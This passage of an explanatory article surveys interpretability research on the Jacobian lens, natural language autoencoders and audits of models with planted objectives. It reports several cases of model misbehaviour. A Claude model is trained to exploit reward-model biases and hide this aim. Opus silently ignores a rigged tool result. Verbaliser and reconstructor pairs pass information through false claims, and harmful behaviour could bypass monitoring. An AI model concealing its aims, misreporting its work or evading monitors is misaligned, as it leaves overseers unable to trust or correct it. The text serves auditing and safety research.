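The result shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. This method takes little compute and often works well in later layers. But each layer can change how the model encodes a concept, and W_U fits only the final encoding, so applying it to earlier layers often produces gibberish.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) present a correction they developed at Anthropic, called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness, but they take no position on whether models have experiences.

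### How the Jacobian lens works

A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues compute one for each layer:

1. They run the model on 1,000 passages of ordinary text.
2. At each position t, they calculate how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ would change the final residual stream, both at that position and at later positions t′.
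3. They average the results over all positions and passages.

In symbols, where E stands for the average:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t

The J-lens multiplies an activation by this matrix before it applies the usual last steps:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Sorting the tokens by score gives a ranked list, and a person reads the words at the top.

The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single passage mixes two things: the words that an activation generally makes the model readier to say, and whatever that passage needs the activation for. Suppose a researcher pushes the residual stream a little way in one direction and records how three tokens' scores change. These figures are invented:

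| Passage | "spider" | "eight" | "Peter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story set in a cellar | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Question about how many legs an animal has | +1 | +4 | 0 |
| Review of a superhero film | +1 | 0 | +4 |
| List of garden animals | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +2 | +1 | +1 |

In the question about legs, the largest effect is on "eight", but few other passages use the concept that way. "Spider" gains in all four passages and has the highest average gain, so the lens would associate this direction with "spider".

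Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses on six sets of prompts, each involving a known intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked these steps higher than the logit lens did on all six sets, though only modestly on two. On one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in earlier layers. A third method, the tuned lens, uses a correction trained to predict the model's output, and it showed "red" almost throughout. It therefore revealed the least about how the model reached the answer, even though it predicted the answer best.

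### Two readouts

When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", it only counted to five. But during the count, the J-lens readouts included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the answer. "Thoughts" and "consciousness" also ranked near the top. In the last few layers, the readout switched to the token the model was about to write.

A readout ranks the whole vocabulary at every layer and position, so anyone who looks through enough of these lists will find a few apt words. The researchers' display also lets viewers choose which words to follow. Words selected this way can look like a running commentary even if they aren't one. A fairer test is a problem where everyone knows in advance which words should appear.

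In one arithmetic example, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, which requires computing 21 and then 42. On a scale where the first layer is 0 and the last is 100, "21" reached the top of the list at around layer 71, "42" about eight layers later, and "49" only in the final layers.

Gurnee and colleagues checked this order without using the J-lens. They replaced one intermediate value at a time, at a single layer, with average activations from other problems. Replacing 21 changed the answer only around layer 71, and replacing 42 changed it around layer 79. The words appeared at the layers where the model was using those values, which is much better evidence than "halfway".

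### Swapping one word for another

Each token has its own J-lens vector, the direction that the lens associates with that token. This makes an intervention test easy to set up. The tester measures how far the activation extends along two of these vectors, then swaps the two amounts and leaves the rest of the activation alone. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant".

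Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After this swap, it answered 6. On 50 similar questions with an unstated intermediate step, the same kind of swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swaps of the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer. This suggests that swapping the intermediate step doesn't change the answer directly, as it might if the vector for "spider" contained a little of "8". In that case, both swaps should work at the same layers.

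The arithmetic problem gives an even clearer result. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced 42 with 63 in Sonnet 4.5, the model's top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. In each case the model carried on calculating from the step where the number was replaced, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with the Texas features.

The swaps are less reliable across a wider range of questions. Gurnee and colleagues tried swapping one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question, such as asking for a country's capital or language. At normal strength, 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, and at double strength, 101 did. Of the normal-strength swaps, 42 of the 48 between countries worked, but none of the 48 between number words did. Most failures involved concepts whose word was only weakly present before the swap. The model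 may handle small numbers without these vectors, or may encode them in a way that the vectors for number words don't match.

### How much of an activation the words cover

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a mixture of enough J-lens vectors can usually reproduce any activation. Such a mixture would tell a reader very little. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts:

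a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every aᵢ ≥ 0

The v's are J-lens vectors and the a's are their strengths. The *J-space* is the set of all activations of this form. For any real activation, the closest point in the J-space is the part that the words cover, and the remainder is the activation minus that part. This decomposition resembles an SAE in which every feature already has a label.

Most of an activation lies outside the J-space. In the middle layers, where the readouts make sense, the J-space part never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained. Gurnee and colleagues also made vectors for individual concepts by asking the model to talk about each one and recording its activations. Only 6–7% of a typical concept vector's variance was in the J-space.

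Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the J-space as less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. This figure is a share of variance, which *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, distinguishes from a share of the model's dimensions and from a measure of information. Variance depends on squared lengths, so if the J-space part of an activation has length 3 and the remainder has length 10, the J-space share is 9/109, or about 8%, even though the J-space part is almost a third as long as the remainder.

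The small part also has most of the influence on some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues split their concept vectors in two and repeated the swaps with each part. In one test, the model had to name something it had just been told to think of, such as a sport, and a swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. In the other, the model answered a question with an unstated step, and a swap succeeded if it changed the model's top answer.

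| What they swapped | Naming an item | Answering through an unstated step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The results in the first column are partly expected, because the J-lens is designed to find directions that affect the model's output. The second column is more informative, because the concept there is never the answer.

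Gurnee and colleagues also tested which abilities depend on the J-space. At every position, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors across a range of layers, but kept those for words the model was about to write. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated step dropped to almost zero. Performance on translation, summarising and sonnet writing fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

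They looked at the features of an SAE to see what the remainder contains. After they excluded features that simply produce the next token, at most about 15% of the dictionary pointed clearly to a few words. Many of the features that didn't point to any words tracked details such as the loop variable in code or the first digit of a page range in a citation. Some of the others may represent concepts that have no single-word name, which this test would also miss.

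### When the words mislead

The words leave out punctuation and page numbers, which a designer could accept. They can also leave out information that affects what the model does, even when the vocabulary has a good word for it.

To continue a text with fixed-width lines, Sonnet 4.5 has to track how many characters are in each line. It breaks the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appear in the readout. When Gurnee and colleagues asked it for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap did not change where it broke the lines.

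A word can also be present without affecting the task. "Spanish" appeared about as often when Sonnet 4.5 was continuing a Spanish passage as when it was naming the language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" made the model identify the language as French and name Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected inserted French sentences.

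Sometimes the word misdescribes the text. When the model was told to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" appeared much higher in its readout. The part of the activation outside the J-space still reflected the actual text. Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise Python from that part, and the instruction barely changed the probe's output. Across four experiments of this kind, genuine examples moved the probes by three to six standard deviations, while instructions to imagine moved them by about one at most.

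Even a relevant word may not show how the model will use it. One prompt described a trip with croissants and the Louvre, then asked for a country that the sentence was not describing. On prompts like this, removing "France" from the earlier middle layers made the model about five times as likely to give the forbidden answer. Removing it had almost no effect when the model was supposed to name the country. "France" can therefore appear in the readout as part of how the model avoids saying it.

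Several words may also stand for one idea. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suspected that the figure of about 25 active concepts was too high for this reason. An experiment that Gurnee and colleagues added later supports this. After the model had read only the word "shark", its readout included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean", so a word can appear in the readout even if the model hasn't read it. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words the model had read were present at once, and just one or two in any single layer.

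The readouts also show the results of steps better than the steps themselves. In the arithmetic problem, "21" appeared already computed, and swapping 4 or 17 for another number barely changed the answer. Sonnet 4.5 seems to do the first addition outside the J-space. Dehaene and colleagues note that, in earlier work, a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. They suspect that the J-space has a similar gap, but say there isn't enough evidence yet.

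Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and its designers want to know whether the model uses postcodes. If it does so automatically, as it does with line lengths, "postcode" may never appear in the readout. Asking the model about postcodes could make the word appear, but the readout would then reflect the question instead of the original assessment. If "postcode" appears without a question, the designers still need an intervention test to find out whether it affects the decision. They could check for an influence that the readout doesn't show by changing the postcode on an application and seeing whether the decision changes.

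Gurnee and colleagues don't think reading the J-space is enough to monitor a model, even though the lens revealed signs of deception in models trained to misbehave. They warn that a harmful behaviour could bypass the J-space if training had made it automatic enough.

### One token at a time

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has no single label for a word or phrase that spans several tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection". "Blackmail" appears only as "black", which a reader could easily mistake for the colour.

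Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a *template lens* for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that led up to it and stopped just before it. The word's vector was the average activation at the end of these passages, adjusted for what all the words had in common. This lens showed "blackmail" in full and worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. However, it sometimes skipped to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone still has to choose the words in advance.

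Longer labels wouldn't solve every problem. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, and the same words could come from a question about a spider's legs or a story about eight spiders. Some readouts make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens.

In roughly the first third of the network, nearly all readouts are noise. The model may not yet have formed concepts it could put into words, or the average may approximate so many later layers too crudely. If the second explanation is right, the J-lens misses concepts the model could put into words as well as those it couldn't.

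The lens can still improve on labels from other methods. One SAE feature was most active on technical writing about subjects such as neutron capture and the Hubble constant, so someone who looked only at those texts might have called it "technical exposition". But its J-lens words included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature also fired on hoax science papers and on a made-up scenario that tests whether a model will resort to blackmail. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model said the scenario was a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28 of 50. This supports the J-lens words over the label "technical exposition".

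### The lens on open models

Computing a J-lens requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot do it for Claude. But Anthropic released its code, and Neuronpedia has published lenses for dozens of open models. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model for the invited commentary.

*J-Space* reports a small test on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using a lens computed from 616 passages of Wikipedia text. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, followed by "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word from layers 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it at the top.

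This matches the pattern in Claude and suggests the method works on a much smaller model from another company. But the result comes from a single prompt with a known answer. The article also doesn't report swapping "spiders" for another animal in Gemma, so the result shows only that the word was readable there.

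## Translating activations into sentences with natural language autoencoders

The J-lens produces only lists of separate words. To get full sentences, researchers train one language model to read another model's activations and describe them.

Some of these readers answer questions. LatentQA, a method by Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt, gives a language model an activation and a question about it, and trains the model to answer correctly. The researchers know the correct answer because they know which instruction shaped the conversation. In one training example, a user asks an assistant for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics. Adam Karvonen, James Chua and colleagues call models like this activation oracles. They found that oracles answer better if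 they are first trained to recover the text that an activation came from.

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions with known answers, but auditors mostly ask questions whose answers nobody knows. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles and found that simply rewording a question could shift their scores by 10% in either direction. The oracles also made confident errors. Asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle claimed that users choose the code "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable, which had nothing to do with the conversation. The researchers had trained these oracles on a single narrow dataset, so others may do better. But any question gives the oracle a hint. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks a user is Russian, the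 oracle can guess "yes" without finding anything in the activation.

### A round trip through English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed the natural language autoencoder (NLA) to avoid the need for questions and known answers. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a piece of English text. It consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the target model, the one whose activations the researchers want to read:

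- The *verbaliser* receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the researchers replace its embedding with the activation. The verbaliser then writes four or five short snippets of text.
- The *reconstructor* reads only this text. It is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. A learned formula turns its own activation at the last token into a guess at the original one.

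If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstructor's guess, the two models train to minimise the average squared distance between the guess and the original:

loss = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

Training has two stages. The first, the warm start, works like this:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that break off at random points and writes a summary of what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point.
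2. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the target model's activations at the same points.
3. The reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.

The second stage uses no supplied summaries. The verbaliser describes new activations, and reinforcement learning rewards it more when the reconstructor's output is closer to the original activation. At the same time, the reconstructor trains on the verbaliser's latest descriptions.

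The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Without a warm start, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Besides the warm start, a penalty discourages this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains that the penalty compares the verbaliser's current probabilities for each next token with those it had after the warm start. The penalty grows as the two move apart, so training has to balance better reconstructions against changes in the verbaliser's writing style. The difference is measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Andreas and colleagues used to compare listeners' beliefs.

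Because of the warm start, the descriptions still have the style of Claude's summaries, which were one model's guesses about what another model was processing.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the warm start. A finished NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical for auditors to run it on every token of a long conversation.

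### Measuring the reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Here h̄ is the mean activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean.

For example, suppose there are only two activations, (0.6, 0.8) from a French recipe and (0.6, −0.8) from an English one. The first number is the same because both texts are recipes, and the sign of the second indicates the language. The mean is (0.6, 0), and each activation is at a squared distance of 0.8² = 0.64 from it. If both descriptions are just "a recipe", the reconstructor receives the same input for both activations. If it returns the mean, the FVE is 0.

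If the descriptions hint at the language, the reconstructor might return (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28). Each guess has a squared error of 0.36² + 0.52² = 0.40, so the FVE is 1 − 0.40/0.64 = 0.375. With clearer descriptions, it might return (0.88, 0.47) and (0.88, −0.47), which reduces each squared error to 0.19 and raises the FVE to 0.71. The FVE of real NLAs improves by about this much, from 0.3–0.4 after the warm start to 0.6–0.8 at the end of training.

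Suppose the first description adds that the recipe is for onion soup, when it is really for an omelette. These activations contain no information about the dish, so a good reconstructor will ignore the claim. The FVE stays at 0.71, so the verbaliser gets no penalty for the false claim.

### Whether better scores mean better descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They tested the descriptions in five settings where they had good reason to expect the activations to contain certain information. Scores improved for all three models as the FVE rose, but some of the gains were small. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved from 83% to 86% on a classification test during reinforcement learning, so it already had nearly all of that ability when this training began.

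They also checked whether the verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a hidden code, which rewriting the text should destroy. Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points all lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) independently found a similar result using a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Another model paraphrased the NLA's descriptions, and the typical paraphrase moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as replacing the description with one of a different activation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far, so word order matters more than the choice of words.

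Another kind of code could survive paraphrasing. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small NLAs on made-up stories and marketplace scenes, where the exact content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the pair came to rely on false claims to pass information. A second reconstructor, trained separately, could make little use of these claims but still used the true ones. If a pair used "king" to signal something unrelated, changing the word to "monarch" might not break the code. Dingeto found such codes only in these artificial settings, but the paraphrasing tests may not rule them out in larger NLAs.

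### Summaries of the text, or something more

A verbaliser could do well on all these tests by summarising what the target model has just read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with access to the original text would probably score highly on their five evaluations. Denamganaï cites Audrey Anurin's finding that released NLAs largely summarise their input. Such a summary is of little use to an auditor, who can read the text directly.

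Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that the target model has but cannot report. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and asked Qwen to identify the age group of a blog post's author, the period of the book an excerpt came from, or the native language of a language learner who had written an essay. They left out texts that gave away the answer. Qwen answered once from the text and once from an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations on that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 question wordings they tried.

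This suggests that the descriptions add something to what Qwen can tell from reading. However, the verbaliser is a language model too, so it may have drawn some of the conclusions itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was also much more accurate than Qwen when it had only the text, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the NLA for this task.

Better evidence comes from models that researchers have fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to twelve of these models, using NLAs trained only on the original versions, before this fine-tuning. The secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions. A verbaliser could not produce the word just by repeating the text, though it might sometimes guess it from the hints.

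In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had an NLA describe the difference. This removes much of what the two models have in common, and the descriptions still revealed the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models.

A verbaliser can sometimes describe a vector that didn't come from any text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave a verbaliser the directions of SAE features instead of activations. For some features, its description matched the texts that activated them most. When they used the reconstructor to score existing labels, the scores were almost always very bad. They stress that the experiments were informal and that they don't know why the labelling sometimes works.

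### From rabbit to mouse

An intervention test can show whether a description is related to what the target model does next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before Opus began the second line, the NLA's description already suggested that the verse would end with that word.

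They tested this in four steps:

1. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. The reconstructor turned both the original and the edited description into activations.
3. They subtracted the first activation from the second, which left the direction of the edit.
4. They added this direction to Opus's real activation at the line break and let it finish the couplet.

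When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other results were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This shows that the description contained information that could affect the ending, but it is weaker evidence that Opus planned the ending. The edit changed every mention of the rabbit, including mentions that only gave the verse's subject. Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so Opus may just have become more likely to write the words that the researchers inserted. A cleaner test would change only the planned ending.

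Another experiment avoided the problem of inserted words. A user asked Opus for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, changing only "reward" to "penalty", and added the resulting direction at a single token of the prompt. The edit did not directly promote any number, yet Opus gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random direction of the same kind. However, Opus's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the publicly available version of the model.

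### Russian answers to English questions

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, Opus replied in Russian to an English message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", Opus still answered in Russian.

They then examined five conversations in which Opus had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before Opus used it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The descriptions suggested that Opus had taken the user for a non-native speaker of English.

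This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. Opus would have learned from such examples to look for signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found examples like this.

The case counts as a success under the use test because the descriptions led the researchers to a fault they could confirm without the NLA. But nobody compared their results with those of a team that had no NLA. Such a team might have found the same examples, because Russian answers to English questions are already a reason to search the training data for mismatched languages.

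### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations. At the line break in the couplet, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appears nowhere in the prompt. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Another model, Haiku 4.5, then picked out the descriptions' claims about the text and checked them. Haiku sometimes made mistakes, so the results are approximate.

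Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description might correctly mention the Joseon dynasty but also name a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were related to the text in this way, which makes them harder to notice because a reader who knows the general subject will find them plausible.

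Claims that appeared at several positions were also more likely to be true. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim from the final token had appeared earlier. Repetition is useful evidence, but the descriptions are not independent. They come from the same verbaliser, and neighbouring activations have a lot in common, so the same mistake can recur.

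The reconstructor provides only a rough test of whether a claim is true. A claim that doesn't reflect the activation shouldn't help to rebuild it, and when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim did hurt the reconstruction more on average than losing a false one. But losing a false claim that was related to the text hurt more than losing an unrelated false one, and the results for individual texts varied too much to be reliable.

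The paper therefore advises people to read for themes, look for repetition and check important claims in other ways. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training, even as FVE rose.

### How little a false claim costs

Later studies changed claims instead of deleting them. Dingeto reversed or replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in the output of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of these changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, because the method also missed most of the topics known to be in the activations. Even so, most individual details seem to have little effect on the reconstruction score, while the general subject has a large effect.

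Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor could distinguish a description from a false alternative. The reconstructor turned each into an activation, and its choice was the one whose activation was closer to the original. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons when the alternative described a different conversation, but only 60.2% of the time when the alternative was the same description with one claim changed. The 95% confidence interval for the second result (47.1% to 72.8%) includes 50%, so it may be no better than guessing.

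Changes that made a description false, such as replacing only the word "trademark" with "copyright", increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim the same increased it by an average of 1.78 degrees.

The result comes from 35 conversations and one NLA, and Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true. Since NLAs often confabulate, some of the changes may have replaced one false claim with another. In those cases, neither version would deserve a higher score, which would push the result towards 50%.

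In an experiment summarised by Denamganaï, Zhang and Turner tested the role of the warm start by training one NLA from plausible descriptions and another from implausible ones. The two reached almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68, but a judge found 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. Reinforcement learning had lowered the first figure from 21% and barely improved the other NLA. The judge, a language model, seems to have been strict, but the difference between the two NLAs is hard to explain if good reconstruction requires true descriptions.

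### Identifying a state without explaining it

These checks all concern claims about the text, but auditors care more about claims about the model, such as what it intends or why it gave an answer. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction cannot support such claims, because a description can identify an activation without explaining what the activation does.

In one hypothetical example, a description contains two claims. The first is that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second claim or replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would barely change the score.

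Two true descriptions can get the same reconstruction score even if only one helps explain the model's reasoning. For example, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, and they would score the same if the reconstructor needed only that concept. But only the first helps explain how a model gets from Dallas to Austin.

Šekrst and Geld accept that such claims can affect the reconstruction, but they argue that the score depends on where a phrase moves the vector, not on whether the phrase is true. In the deletion experiment, false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. They interpret this as consistent with a reconstructor that responds to how close a claim is to the subject.

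Šekrst and Geld distinguish reconstruction from steering in the rabbit and reward experiments. Editing the description made the reconstructor produce a different activation, but researchers had to test Opus itself to show that the difference affected its behaviour. In the reward experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the description captured a belief about which numbers earned a reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might instead represent the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer, and that the same edit could change Opus's choice in either case.

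Their argument is a sound objection to the score. Denamganaï's results and the experiment with implausible descriptions support it, although both concern claims about the text. The argument doesn't show that descriptions of a model's processing are usually false. Its examples are also idealised, since a real activation contains far more than one concept, and a claim about purpose may help to identify the activation.

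The interventions show that Opus's choice depends on information about the reward, and that the reconstructor can turn an edited description into a vector that changes this information. They do not establish that Opus has a belief about the reward, but a developer auditing whether a model is responding to a reward formula may not need to know whether the model has beliefs.

The best evidence that an NLA can describe a process correctly comes from another case, in which a user asked Opus to solve a sum with a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for a number ending in 91 were active before the tool ran,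 and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

Here too, a second method provided the support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to suggest explanations, then checking them with other methods. Šekrst and Geld object that this check is unavailable where it matters most, because nobody can observe whether a real model has a hidden aim or believes that someone is testing it.

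This objection is too strong if the aim affects behaviour. A claim about an aim then predicts what the model will do when someone changes the relevant state, and a tester can check that prediction without knowing the model's true aim. Šekrst and Geld themselves propose a similar test, in which a tester edits the claim about purpose, checks whether the reconstruction changes and, if it does, uses the difference to steer the model. But this test cannot distinguish between two accounts that predict the same behaviour, such as a belief that even numbers earn a reward and a tendency to follow the formula.

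Šekrst and Geld also want claims that identify a state to be in a separate field from claims about its purpose, with untested claims about purpose marked as hypotheses. This would help because the text reads like an explanation even when nobody has checked it. Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The announcement warns that descriptions can be wrong, but Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who remembers only the subtitle could treat a description as testimony, or the absence of one as proof of innocence.

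### Attempts to make the claims true

One response is to change the target model. Dingeto trained models with an extra objective that kept chosen facts easy to read from their activations. In the artificial settings, new NLAs then stated these facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. With Pythia-160M, a small real language model, a probe could read the chosen content reliably, but an NLA stated it correctly only 44% to 46% of the time. The method also requires developers to choose the facts in advance, so it can't reveal a concept they haven't thought of.

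Bazzani and Mossing changed the verbaliser's reward but not the target model. After 500 rounds of the usual training, they added 50 in which Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text and what might follow it. True claims raised the reward and false ones lowered it. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. The main drawback was that the NLA became less likely to detect a concept that the researchers had inserted into the activations. The improved version also read activations from several layers and earlier positions.

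Using this reward throughout training worked badly because the verbaliser learned to be vague. One passage announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the extra reward from the start described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is less likely to be wrong but much less informative.

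More of the usual training doesn't solve the problem either. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or a plausible method behind a maths answer, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser may have dropped this information to make room for details that help the reconstructor more.

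The extra reward also does little to answer Šekrst and Geld's objection. The judge can compare a description with the text, but it cannot check what the model was doing internally. It is therefore instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state.

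## Audits of models with planted objectives and unspoken beliefs

Nobody can look up a real model's objective, so it is hard to tell whether an auditor's labels have led to the right answer. Researchers can get around this by planting a secret in a model and asking auditors who haven't been told what it is to find it. They can then count how often auditors succeed with and without a particular tool, which makes this a proper use test.

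### A model trained to please a flawed judge

The best-known secret of this kind, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks and colleagues (2025), concerns reward models. Developers often make a language model more helpful by first training a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has biases, the language model can learn to exploit them instead of giving better answers.

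Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do this deliberately:

1. They trained it on synthetic documents about an invented study, supposedly from the University of Oxford, which claimed that all reward models share 52 biases. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. They trained it to act on 47 of these biases when it answered users.
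3. They trained it to conceal this, even under direct questioning.

The other five biases help to show what the model learned, because a model that had only picked up 47 odd habits would not be expected to show five more. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a public copy from Llama 3.3 70B, and it acted on biases that they had left out of the second stage. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models supposedly like. Concealment fits this aim, because one of the supposed biases is a strong dislike of answers that admit flaws in this kind of training.

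Marks and colleagues then challenged four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with their model. Three teams succeeded, using SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing its aim. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, failed. This comparison doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data, which included the invented study.

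One trick was to have the model continue a text about "the assistant" instead of speaking as the assistant. In the original model, 11.4% of these continuations revealed something about reward-model biases. After Sheshadri and colleagues trained the Llama copy not to confess, almost none of its continuations did.

### Agents as auditors

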